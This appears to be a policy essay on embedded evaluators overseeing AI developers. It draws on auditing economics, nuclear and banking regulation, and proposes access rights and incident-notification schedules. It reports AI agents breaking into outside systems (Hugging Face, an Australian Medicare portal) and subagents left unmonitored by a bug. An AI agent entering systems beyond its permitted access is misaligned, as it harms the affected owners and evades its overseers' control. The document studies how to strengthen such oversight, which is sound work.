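Boeing's delegates owed their careers to the company they watched. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1986) shows that an overseer employed by someone else can face a similar temptation. Tirole's model has three levels: a principal who wants the truth, a supervisor who looks for it, and an agent the supervisor watches. For AI, the principal might be the public or the home organisation, the supervisor an embedded overseer, and the agent a developer.

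In Tirole's model, the agent's output depends on effort and on working conditions, and the principal sees only the output. When conditions are easy, the agent can work less and claim they were hard. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of the true conditions and sometimes finds nothing. The supervisor can hide proof but cannot forge it, so an agent who would be hurt by the proof may pay the supervisor to report finding nothing. The principal cannot tell this lie from an honest report of finding nothing, much as investors in Dye's model cannot tell whether a silent manager has a forecast.

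Proof that conditions were hard needs no such protection, because the agent wants the principal to see it. The principal therefore has to worry only about evidence that hurts the agent, and Tirole shows that the best response is to reward the supervisor for reporting it. The reward must be at least as large as what the agent would offer the supervisor to stay silent.

A simplified version shows what this might cost. Let *B* be the developer's loss if the overseer reports a particular piece of evidence. The developer would spend up to *B* to prevent the report. Outright bribery is risky, so the payment would probably take the form of a later contract, a job or continued access, which may be worth less to the overseer than it costs the developer. If the overseer values each dollar of such favours at a fraction *f*, the best offer is worth *fB*. Suppose also that someone else discovers a concealment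 with probability *d*, and that the overseer then loses *L* in reputation and future work. A self-interested overseer will report the evidence if the reward *w* satisfies

*w* ≥ *fB* − *dL*

Suppose a finding would delay a product at a cost of $50 million and the overseer values favours at 20 cents on the dollar. If there is no chance that concealment would be discovered, the reward for reporting the finding has to be at least $10 million, nearly three quarters of what METR raised in 2024. If discovery would cost the overseer $20 million in future work, a one-in-five chance of it lowers the minimum reward to $6 million, and at an even chance no reward is needed.

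The formula also gives cheaper options than outbidding the developer. A ban on later employment lowers *f* because it removes one of the favours a developer can offer. A second evaluator who repeats some of the work raises *d*. Giving the developer time to fix a fault before publication lowers *B*, and Tirole's principal does something similar by changing the agent's contract so that silence is worth less. Many overseers would report the evidence without any reward, but the model helps in designing an arrangement that does not depend on knowing which ones.

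Rewards for bad news work in the model because nobody can forge proof, but much of what an evaluator reports about an AI developer is judgement. An overseer paid a bonus for every alarming conclusion would have a reason to reach more of them. The evaluators' open letter of 18 September rejects any payment or reward that depends on the findings, which also excludes Tirole's remedy. Rewards could instead depend on accuracy, if someone can check it.

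### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested such an arrangement on polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The state required certain plants to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For two years, the researchers worked with the regulator to change this for about half of 473 plants, selected at random, while the rest kept the old system.

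The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the plants in the new system. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover a real audit. Soon after the audits, independent engineers measured the same pollutants again at a random sample of plants, a procedure called a back-check. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

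The researchers also took independent readings at plants in the old system and found that 59% exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot. Auditors had reported that 7% did, and many of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Many auditors worked under both systems at once. They reported truthfully for the pool but kept underreporting pollution at the plants that hired them directly, so the incentives mattered more than the honesty of individual auditors.

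The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the worst polluters. This suggests that honest reports changed what managers did. The experiment introduced the changes together, so it cannot show how much random assignment, central payment or back-checks each contributed.

### What carries over to AI developers

Central payment is the easiest part to copy. Developers could pay a fixed levy into a fund that hires the evaluators, so no developer could reward a lenient report with a larger fee. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) favours pooled or government funding in the long term. Such a fund could start with two or three developers.

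Random assignment needs more participants than AI evaluation has. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors who could all take the same measurements. Freedman told NPR that only a few dozen organisations in the world evaluate AI, and they specialise, so SecureBio cannot take Transluce's place in judging alignment tests. Developers also want limits on evaluators who work for a rival, which would shrink the pool further. The administrator of a fund could still choose each evaluator after hearing the developer's objections. The evaluator would then not owe the job to the developer, which is the most useful feature of random assignment.

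A second evaluator could back-check some of the work by rerunning a sample of attacks on a monitoring system, or rereading a sample of agent transcripts, and comparing the results. A judgement that a model is unlikely to deceive its developers can't be checked by taking a second measurement, as a pollution reading from a chimney can. Models also change within weeks, so the developer would have to keep the version that the first evaluator tested.

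The regulator is the hardest part to reproduce. Gujarat's pollution board could order a plant to close, which gave managers a reason to fear an honest report. An embedded evaluator's report may lead only to embarrassment, and the developer can decline to renew the arrangement. A central fund would remove the developer's control over the evaluator's pay, but not over the evaluator's access.

### Anthropic's choice of Faculty

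Anthropic, the company under review, picked its first embedded evaluator and pays it directly, the same arrangement that the Gujarat experiment replaced. Anthropic and Accenture, which owns Faculty, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation.

The two companies were already partners. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture to bring Claude to large companies, and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, says Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

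These ties conflict with the conditions in the evaluators' open letter, published the day Anthropic announced the deal. Under the letter's conditions, evaluators "should not have other significant commercial business" with leading AI developers, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Developers also should not own or govern them. A fixed fee from the developer is compatible with these conditions, so the objection to Faculty rests more on Accenture's other business than on who pays for the evaluation.

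Financial auditors have faced the same problem. *Who Watches the Watchers?* (Lee and Crenshaw, 2020), a statement by two members of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes an inherent conflict when companies hire and pay their own auditors. It adds that the four largest accounting firms earned close to two thirds of their revenue from consulting, tax and other services, so an auditor may have more to lose than the audit fee.

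Accenture's position is more awkward in one respect. It earns money by helping businesses adopt Claude, so a report that made Claude look unsafe could cost it sales even if Anthropic did nothing in response. In Tirole's model the agent has to compensate the supervisor for staying silent, whereas here the overseer's parent company would bear part of the loss if the overseer spoke. But Accenture is a very large company and an important customer, so it could survive a quarrel with Anthropic more easily than a small nonprofit could.

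Anthropic has answered part of the criticism. It says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is important and urgent, and that there is no settled system yet for funding independent evaluation. It also sees Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI as an advantage. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that independence and transparency are critical because evaluators are only useful if people trust them. Neither reply addresses the joint business. When NPR asked about it, Anthropic did not respond, and Accenture referred to press releases that did not mention the possible conflict.

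In its October update, Anthropic wrote that an independent evaluator should not own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. This test is easier to pass than the open letter's, because a firm of Accenture's size can do a great deal of business with Anthropic without depending on it.

Anthropic could reduce the problem by separating Faculty's evaluators from the Accenture staff who sell Claude, so that sales don't affect the evaluators' pay or promotion. It could also let METR, which has more access, repeat a random sample of Faculty's tests as a back-check. Faculty would then know in advance that METR might catch a lenient result.

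### Working without a fee

METR says it took no payment from OpenAI for its report on the Hugging Face break-in, according to CNBC. It also says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. Tom's Guide reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement too. METR therefore has no fee to lose when it publishes an unwelcome finding.

METR does have other ties to AI developers. AFP reports that critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR has disclosed that free use of AI models and access to unreleased ones give it an incentive to stay on good terms with developers. It shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with AI company employees. NPR reports that METR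 recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs possible bias against the skills a project needs.

The report on the Hugging Face break-in offers direct evidence that such pressure can affect an unpaid evaluator. METR and Redwood Research stood by their findings. But according to Reuters, they acknowledged that they had considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents when making some decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. Their concern was partly for the public, which learns more if developers keep inviting evaluators, but it still gave OpenAI some influence over the report.

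METR's disclosures make its ties easier to judge than Accenture's. METR also charges the developer no fee and has no sales partnership with it, so the developer has fewer favours to offer. But donors may have their own interests, and they can withdraw support just as a client can. Multi-year grants from a pool of several donors would protect a nonprofit better than reliance on one or two.

### How long to stay

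An overseer needs time to learn how a company works. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI for their investigation and needed six. Charnock and colleagues compare fixed stays, stays that last until the evaluator has answered the agreed questions, and a continuous presence. A fixed stay is the easiest to plan, but the evaluator may have to leave just as an unexpected problem emerges. Charnock and colleagues favour a continuous presence, mainly because AI developers change their models and safeguards so often that the findings of a short visit soon go out of date.

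Accounting research gives some support for long relationships. *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports* (Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds, 2002) found lower-quality accounts when the audit firm had served a client for only two or three years than when it had served for four to eight. It found no decline in relationships of nine years or more. However, the study measured how long the firm had served the client, and the firm may have changed the individual auditors during that time.

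The longer an overseer stays, the greater the risk of capture, a gradual drift towards serving the organisation they oversee. Jin and Lee, in *A Tale of Repetition* (2018), examined restaurant inspections in Florida from 2003 to 2010. Inspectors new to a restaurant reported 12.7% to 17.5% more violations than those on their second visit. The gap was wider where the previous inspector had visited many times. Part of the gap arose because some inspectors are stricter than others, but part came from the newcomer's fresh eyes. Inspectors may miss familiar faults even if they have no wish to please the owner.

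The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepts some of this risk in return for local knowledge. It keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power station and limits each inspector to seven years at the same site. When one leaves, the successor can consult the agency's records and the other resident inspector.

Seven years may be far too long to prevent capture. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had not acted on the dangers at large banks. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) describes supervisors who deferred too much to the banks, which made them less forceful in looking for problems and following them up. One interviewee reported seeing capture set in within three weeks of a supervisor starting the job. Staff were also reluctant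 to contradict their superiors, so a supervisor who resisted the bank might get little support within the New York Fed.

Beim relied on interviews with people looking back after a disaster, and did not measure how common the problem was. But if his account is right, rotation alone would have done little, because new supervisors would have joined the same deferential culture. An embedded evaluator may have more reason to defer than the New York Fed's supervisors did, because those supervisors could return to a bank whether or not its managers liked them.

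Rules on later employment make it harder for a bank to reward a lenient examiner with a job. Under American law, a senior examiner who has been responsible for a bank for at least two of the last twelve months of government service may not take paid work from that bank for a year after leaving. But a year is a short wait for a valuable post, and the law does not stop the examiner from joining one of the bank's competitors.

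The prospect of an industry job may not always encourage leniency. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found that more staff moved from regulators to the private sector when enforcement was stricter. Banks seem to want people who understand demanding rules, which would give an ambitious examiner a reason to be thorough. The study tracked career moves, not what examiners overlooked, so it cannot rule out favours in individual cases.

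Cooling-off periods would also protect AI developers' trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues suggest the periods could cover jobs at the assessed developer and its competitors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists cool-off periods and conflict disclosures among the protocols for its four assessors. A long ban covering every major developer would shut an evaluator out of much of the profession, and might discourage the best-qualified people from applying.

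OpenAI's present engagements are so short that assessors' lack of local knowledge is probably a bigger danger than capture. Some assessors have worked with the company before. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work with OpenAI on testing methods that aim to prevent models from scheming. That work will help Apollo Research's staff find their way around OpenAI, but it is also a reason to have someone outside the relationship review their conclusions.

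METR's access to Anthropic is meant to continue, so METR could keep its six places there and rotate the people who fill them. Replacing each person every two years would require three new people a year, which is a lot for an organisation with fewer than 50 staff. If the postings overlapped, experienced members could teach newcomers how the systems work, while newcomers questioned what the others had stopped noticing. Where an evaluator cannot spare the people, Charnock and colleagues suggest that its staff who are not posted at the developer review the findings from time to time. This requires far fewer people, provided that the developer lets the reviewers see the evidence.

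## Access rights and the developer's duty to notify

Fresh reviewers can only question evidence that has reached the overseer. Two kinds of rules affect how much evidence the overseer receives. A right of access lets the overseer open a system, question an engineer or read a file on request. A duty to notify requires the developer to report named events within a set time, even if no one has asked.

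An overseer needs both access rights and a duty on the developer to notify. An overseer with only access has to know where to look, and may never open the log that records a break-in because nothing has suggested there was one. Notifications cover only what the developer's staff have noticed and taken seriously, and without access the overseer cannot check whether they reported everything.

### What an evaluator could ask to see

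Charnock and colleagues propose access terms that cover infrastructure, staff and documents. They expect most assessments to need all three, so that an evaluator can compare the claims in a document with the system's behavior and its engineers' accounts of it.

Infrastructure includes monitoring systems, source code, internal models and the sandboxes, or closed environments, in which agents run. With this access, an evaluator can attack a safeguard directly and trace an alarm through the company to see whether anyone responds. During its March pilot at Anthropic, METR found a bug that left subagents, helpers that an agent starts to do part of its work, unmonitored. Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours. Attacks on live systems can set off false alarms or disrupt real work. Charnock and colleagues suggest labelling the evaluator's traffic so that staff can filter out the alerts. But a label that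 everyone can see would spoil any test of how staff respond, so it would be better for only one or two people to hold the list of planned attacks.

Access to staff means interviews, questionnaires, demonstrations, meetings and internal messaging channels. Engineers know a good deal about their systems that nobody has written down, and an evaluator in a meeting can see whether a company follows its written procedure. But the evaluator's presence may lead staff to censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to a channel the evaluator cannot see.

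The documents include incident reports, agent logs, board minutes and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). An evaluator can check the developer's tests for weak attacks or gaps in coverage, and use past incidents to choose which systems to examine first.

Parity of access gives an outside evaluator the same access as a chosen group of the developer's staff, such as its risk assessors, so the two sides do not have to negotiate every item in advance. If the risk assessors get a new dashboard, the evaluator gets it too. But the evaluator also has the same gaps in access. If the developer keeps its risk assessors away from plans for the next training run, the evaluator will not see those plans either. Equal permissions also do not give the evaluator the tips that a risk assessor picks up from friends on other teams.

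No contract can list everything an evaluator will need. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend that developers grant further requests for relevant information unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and that they share that reason with the evaluator. Developers must then justify each refusal, which leaves a record. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that considering requests could delay a review. The rule also needs a time limit, because one of the current engagements at OpenAI lasts only six weeks, and a request left unanswered for a month is close to a refusal.

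The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how much such requests can matter. METR and Redwood Research asked OpenAI how it had put together the data they were analysing, and requested a fuller set of transcripts because the first had limitations. But they could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data.

### What developers stand to lose

Trade secrets are the most obvious concern. An evaluator who spends months among engineers learns how they approach problems and what is in their files, and a contract cannot erase that knowledge. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer already takes this risk with its employees, who may be free to join a competitor directly. An evaluator bound by a cooling-off period could in some respects pose less risk.

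Legal exposure is harder to manage. When Capital One suffered a data breach, a federal court ordered the bank to produce a report by its security consultant. Board minutes and incident reports that a developer shares with an evaluator could also be disclosed in a lawsuit. While embedding remains voluntary, companies can avoid this risk by refusing to admit evaluators. The contract can require an evaluator to warn the developer of any legal demand, where the law allows, and to ask the court to protect sensitive material. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers will have to accept most of the remaining risk, because a review that could never uncover wrongdoing would provide little assurance.

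Hosting an evaluator also takes time from engineers, security staff and lawyers, who may have to remove personal data from documents before sharing them. A standard contract and a staff member who coordinates requests would reduce the time needed. Much of the remaining work resembles what a company does for any new employee.

Each of the usual safeguards answers a real concern, and each can become an obstruction if the developer takes it too far.

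| Safeguard | Reasonable use | Point at which it blocks the review |
|---|---|---|
| Company computers | Keep sensitive files on machines the developer controls | Managers of the team under review can read the evaluator's notes |
| Activity logs | Detect misuse of access | The team under review can see which systems the evaluator is examining |
| Limits on copies | Keep code and model weights in the building | Colleagues at the home organisation cannot check the evidence for a finding |
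| Access limited to the task | Keeps evaluators out of unrelated projects | Every unexpected lead requires a new round of approval |
| Escorts | Protect secure areas | Staff can speak to the evaluator only with a chaperone |
| Legal review of notes | Removes privileged or customer information | Lawyers hold the notes for weeks or remove embarrassing facts |

Other fields use some of these safeguards and still allow a thorough review. In American patent cases, experts read the other side's source code on a secured computer at its lawyers' offices. They cannot take copies away, and the lawyers log each inspection. Charnock and colleagues suggest that strict limits on what leaves the building could make a developer more willing to give the evaluator generous access on site.

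### Where nuclear regulators drew the line

American nuclear law offers a practical way to distinguish precautions from obstruction. Section 50.70 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires the operator of a nuclear plant to give inspectors "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to what regular plant employees have. The inspectors must first identify themselves and follow the plant's security and radiation rules.

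In 1979 Wisconsin Electric, operator of the Point Beach plant, told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that it would comply with the rule on inspector access by holding an entrance meeting and then providing an escort. It worried about who would pay if an inspector caused damage, and it considered the wait for an escort minor. According to the NRC's *Inspector Access to Facilities*, the agency's lawyers responded that an operator could require inspectors to have the same training and initial escorting as its own employees, and could escort visiting inspectors in vital, radioactive or contaminated areas. But they said an operator would break the rule if it held an inspector at the gate for longer than a regular employee.

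AI developers could compare an evaluator's access with that of the company's own risk assessors. It is reasonable to require evaluators to use the same locked-down laptops and pass the same background checks. If an evaluator needs a lawyer's approval to open a file that a risk assessor can open without it, the developer is restricting the review. The comparison works less well for material that leaves the company, because risk assessors do not normally write public reports about their employer, so some extra checking of that material is fair.

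The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also prefers reviewing information before release to restricting inspectors' access to it. When someone asked it to limit resident inspectors' access to proprietary information, the agency called the restriction inappropriate. Federal employees have a legal duty to keep such information confidential, and the agency checks inspection reports for it before releasing them. An evaluator from a nonprofit has no such statutory duty, so the contract has to require confidentiality.

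Under section 50.70, employees may not tell others at the plant that an inspector has arrived. According to a 1988 letter to the NRC on behalf of Baltimore Gas and Electric and other utilities, the agency proposed this ban because employees had compromised unannounced inspections by warning colleagues that inspectors were present. Staff at an AI developer could get a similar warning from the evaluator's activity log. The security team needs the log to detect misuse, but should not share it with the people whose systems the evaluator is examining.

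Under the nuclear rule, the NRC rather than the plant also supplies its inspectors' communication equipment. AI developers have good reason to insist on company laptops for sensitive files, but an evaluator should also have a phone that the developer does not control for calling their home organisation.

### Reporting without a request

Charnock and colleagues come close to a duty to notify when they discuss reviews that begin after an agreed trigger, such as a serious incident or the failure of a safety control. They note that many triggers will be visible only inside the developer, so evaluators will depend on it for accurate and timely reports. But their recommended contract terms do not set a deadline for those reports.

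Nuclear operators have worked under such deadlines for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987), section 50.9 of its rules, imposes two duties. First, the information an operator gives the NRC, and the records the NRC requires it to keep, must be complete and accurate in all material respects. Second, an operator that identifies information as having a significant implication for public health and safety must report it within two working days. The second duty covers dangers that no other reporting rule does, but an operator violates it only by failing to report something whose significance it has already recognised. An operator that never studies a worrying reading therefore doesn't have to report it under this rule.

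Section 50.72 leaves less to the operator's judgement because it lists the events that must be reported. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, an operator must tell the NRC within one hour if it declares an emergency. It has four hours to report a shutdown that the plant's technical specifications require, and eight hours to report serious damage to a main safety barrier. The four-hour deadline also covers any health or safety event that the operator plans to announce in a news release.

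These reports go to the operations centre of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), so they do not depend on a resident inspector understanding a problem and passing it on. The NRC's *Immediate Reporting of Significant Events at Operating Nuclear Power Reactors* describes a dedicated telephone line for them and a duty officer available 24 hours a day.

The first call can be incomplete. While the event continues, the operator must immediately report any worsening, the results of its investigations and "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". It must also keep a line open if the NRC asks. An operator therefore cannot withhold a report on the grounds that it is still working out what happened.

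A deadline also needs a starting point. Most of the one-hour and four-hour limits run from the event itself, which is reasonable for a reactor shutdown because an alarm sounds in the control room as it happens. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensee event report system* allows 60 days from discovery for a fuller written report. Deadlines for reporting problems with AI agents are more likely to need to run from discovery, because the evidence may sit unread in a log for weeks.

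Too much reporting can hide what matters. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) cut back reports of events with little or no safety significance. The NRC's *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency Events* (2021) describes a petition from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry trade association, to end immediate notification of everything short of an emergency. The NRC agreed to consider the petition when revising its rules. Operators have an interest in reporting less, but the agency's own cuts in 2000 suggest that some of the reports were of little use.

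Section 50.72 exempts some failures of a single component from notification if a backup in the same system was working. Similarly, an AI developer could choose not to report a case where one monitor missed something that another flagged. The evaluator should still be able to browse a log of such minor faults, because several of them together may point to something worse.

### Davis-Besse

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had resident inspectors at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, and access rights and reporting duties were in force there when workers found a large cavity in the lid of its reactor vessel in March 2002. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten through the steel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold back the pressure.

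The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, examined the failure in *NRC Needs to More Aggressively and Comprehensively Resolve Issues Related to the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Plant's Shutdown* (2004). It found that inspectors knew of signs of leakage and corrosion but did not recognise their importance or fully communicate them. The NRC regarded the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, as a good performer, so it carried out fewer inspections and asked fewer questions. The NRC's own task force concluded in 2002 that the damage was preventable and that the agency had failed to bring together information it already had.

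Broader access would probably not have helped inspectors who did not recognise what they were seeing. An explanation from the company might have helped, since its staff had cleaned the lid and seen rust-coloured deposits on it. But the company had not properly followed up on the deposits either, and section 50.9 required it to volunteer information only about dangers it had identified.

FirstEnergy also misled the regulator. In 2001 the NRC wanted plants at risk of cracked tubes to inspect the tubes by the end of the year, but FirstEnergy persuaded it to let Davis-Besse run until February. In a 2006 agreement with federal prosecutors, the company's nuclear subsidiary accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC while arguing for the delay, and it agreed to pay $28 million. A duty to notify would not have prevented deliberate lies, but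 the duty to give the NRC accurate information made them easier to punish.

An AI developer could reduce the first problem by reporting measurements when they cross a fixed threshold, so that staff would not have to decide whether a figure was alarming. For example, it could notify the evaluator whenever the share of agent traffic that no monitor has read rises above 5%.

### JPMorgan

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, the unit that invested the bank's surplus deposits, lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers pay their debts. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, had dozens of examiners stationed at JPMorgan. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined what they had known.

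According to the subcommittee, JPMorgan did not alert the OCC when the portfolio grew more than tenfold in 2011. Early in 2012, as losses mounted, the bank left the portfolio's results out of routine reports to the examiners. On 13 April 2012, the bank's chief financial officer told investors that regulators could see the positions at any time and regularly received information about them. The examiners could have demanded this information, but the subcommittee found that the bank had not been reporting it regularly.

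The examiners also missed chances to ask questions. They did not investigate when the reports they did receive showed that the unit had repeatedly exceeded its risk limits, and they did not notice that figures had disappeared from the reports.

A fixed reporting form would have made the omission easier to spot, because a missing portfolio would have left a blank. Having a named manager regularly sign a statement that no reportable event had occurred would help even more. The manager would then have to report a bad result or put a false statement on record, and could not hide it by saying nothing, as companies do in the models of strategic silence.

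### A notification schedule for an AI developer

The illustrative schedule below adapts the nuclear rules to an AI developer. The evaluator is the person on site, and the home organisation keeps a duty phone that someone always answers.

| Event | Deadline | Sender | Recipient | Consequence of lateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent is acting outside its permitted environment | 1 hour after the first credible alarm | Security duty officer | Evaluator and home organisation | Similar runs stop until the report arrives |
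| An agent has entered an outside system without permission | 24 hours after the first credible evidence; 72 hours for the system's owner | Head of security | Evaluator, home organisation and the owner's security team | The home organisation may warn the owner itself |
| A monitor or other safeguard was not working | 24 hours after discovery | Engineer in charge of it | Evaluator | The board receives a written explanation |
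| A test result contradicts a published safety claim | 2 working days after the first result | Head of model testing | Evaluator and home organisation | The next public report gives the dates of the result and the notice |
| The developer plans to give agents wider permissions | 5 working days before the change | Project manager | Evaluator | The change waits |
| New facts emerge about a reported event | Daily until the event is under control, then weekly | Sender of the first report | Everyone who received the first report | The board receives a written explanation |
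| No event on this list has come to light | Every Monday | Senior employee responsible for safety | Evaluator and home organisation | The evaluator may open an inquiry without further approval |

The deadline for reporting a break-in runs from the first credible evidence. If it ran from when the developer confirmed what happened, a slow investigation would postpone it. Some early reports will be false alarms, which is tolerable when they go to an evaluator bound by confidentiality. The owner of the affected system gets its warning up to two days later, which gives the developer time to rule out simple mistakes.

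One person is responsible for sending each report, because two people who know about a problem may each assume that the other has reported it. That person needs a deputy for holidays and weekends. Other employees should also be free to tell the evaluator directly, though they may need protection if they do.

An embedded evaluator cannot fine a developer, so the schedule relies on consequences that the contract can set in advance. Pausing a run or delaying a change makes the developer lose time, which it may mind more than making a modest payment. Fines payable to the evaluator would create the same bias as a bonus for alarming findings. Publishing the dates of a late report may not deter a developer from reporting late when reporting on time would have delayed a major product.

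These deadlines are judgement calls, and a developer might reasonably argue for two days instead of one. It would have a weaker case for removing them, since its own security team already has to decide how quickly to escalate an alarm.

### The Medicare intrusion

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent doing research on medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence that it accessed patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact relatively minor.

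OpenAI found the intrusion while reviewing old agent activity after the Hugging Face break-in. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, citing documents presented to the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion internally by 12 August. OpenAI told the government on 10 September by emailing an address that the agency responsible for Medicare had set up for public security tips. The agency's staff read the email about 36 hours later. On 15 September they confirmed the flaw, informed Australia's cyber intelligence agency and took the site offline.

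Notice came 84 days after the intrusion. Up to 55 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded the intrusion, and at least 29 passed afterwards.

| Step | What happened | Under the schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the site | 18 June | 18 June |
| OpenAI records the intrusion | By 12 August | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells an embedded evaluator | No standing duty to do so | By 13 August |
| OpenAI tells the Australian agency | 10 September | By 15 August |
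| Agency takes the site offline | 15 September | About 21 August, if it took as long to respond |

If the deadline had run from discovery, the notice would have come at least 26 days earlier. The main benefit would have been closing the flaw sooner, since anyone else who found it might have used it until the site went offline.

OpenAI said it waited because it wanted to finish investigating and then give the affected agencies a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). This is a reasonable aim for a final report, and a premature warning can waste a government's time, but the email described a flaw that the agency could start checking while OpenAI was still investigating. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and wrote that it should have handled its response better. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer,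 told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI now promises immediate notice and regular updates, and that Kwon said it would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

OpenAI had already adopted a timetable for publishing incidents. On 18 September, an aide to the Australian minister in charge of the agency quoted news reports that OpenAI would publish incidents "ready for disclosure" within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within 12. OpenAI decides when an incident is ready, and the timetable does not limit how long it can take to decide.

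The choice of recipient added to the delay. The email went unread for a day and a half, and a call to the agency's security operations centre, which is staffed around the clock, could have avoided most of that wait. Australia was also slow to escalate the incident. The agency initially rated its impact as low, and Information Age reports that the prime minister's office learned of it only on 19 September, nine days after the email. A developer's duty to notify cannot fix such delays inside a government.

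A deadline that runs from discovery could not have shortened the 55 days before OpenAI recorded the intrusion, because nobody with a duty to report it knew it had happened. A deadline that runs from the intrusion itself would have passed before OpenAI found out. Such a deadline might encourage developers to watch their agents more closely, since ignorance would no longer excuse them. It might also discourage them from searching old records, which is how OpenAI found this intrusion. If the deadline runs from discovery, however, a developer can postpone it by not looking.

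Developers therefore need a separate duty to look for incidents. A contract could require the developer to monitor every agent with internet access, review each serious alarm within two days and report how many remain unreviewed. The evaluator could use its access rights to check that the developer was doing so. Reading agent records at random would be unlikely to turn up a particular break-in. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, and an evaluator who read 10,000 out of one billion would have a one-in-100,000 chance of picking any given run. The evaluator could instead plant a few imitation break-ins and count how many the monitors caught.

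Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and would add monitoring during the training of new models. If the monitoring works, OpenAI should detect a future intrusion while the agent is still running or soon after, and the period for reporting it would start then.

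## Hearing from the developer's employees

Monitors and notification schedules cover events that somebody anticipated. Employees also know which procedures people skip and who argued against a decision before managers made it. An overseer can learn this only if staff are willing to talk and know they are allowed to.

### What staff know that records leave out

Written procedures often differ from what people do. A log might show that engineers closed every serious alarm from a monitor within two days, while the engineers know they close alarms in batches without reading them.

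Engineers also tend to know about the gaps in their own work before anyone reports them. Reuters reports that METR and Redwood Research received the fuller transcripts they had requested for the Hugging Face investigation only on the last of three visits. Someone who had helped compile the first set might have been able to warn them on the first day that it was incomplete.

Records of a decision often leave out the arguments against it. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI staff disagreed about how much METR should see in that investigation. Mia Glaese, a vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from viewing the company's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. An evaluator who read only the agreed scope would not learn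 that an OpenAI researcher had thought it too narrow. Dissenters may be wrong, but their objections suggest what an evaluator could check first.

### Ways of asking

| Method | Main use | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | Comparing several people's answers to the same questions | The developer chooses or coaches the interviewees |
| Questionnaire written by the evaluator | Finding out how common a problem is | Staff doubt that their answers are anonymous |
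| Attending meetings | Seeing how people weigh a risk before they decide | Staff settle awkward matters beforehand |
| Reading message channels | Seeing what staff tell each other | Staff move to private chats, or an outsider misreads a joke |
| Informal talk | Hearing about problems the evaluator would not have asked about | The evaluator hears mostly from friendly people who sit nearby |

For its 2025 review of Anthropic, METR used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Key employees can explain how a whole system fits together, but they may have helped design it and may no longer do the daily work, so an evaluator should also interview some employees chosen at random from a staff list.

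Suppose five people in a team of 40 know about a flaw. If the evaluator interviews ten of the 40 at random, there is a 78% chance of including at least one of the five. If only one person knows, the chance is 25%. Asking each interviewee who else understands the system would improve those odds. If the developer chooses the ten, it can leave out everyone who knows.

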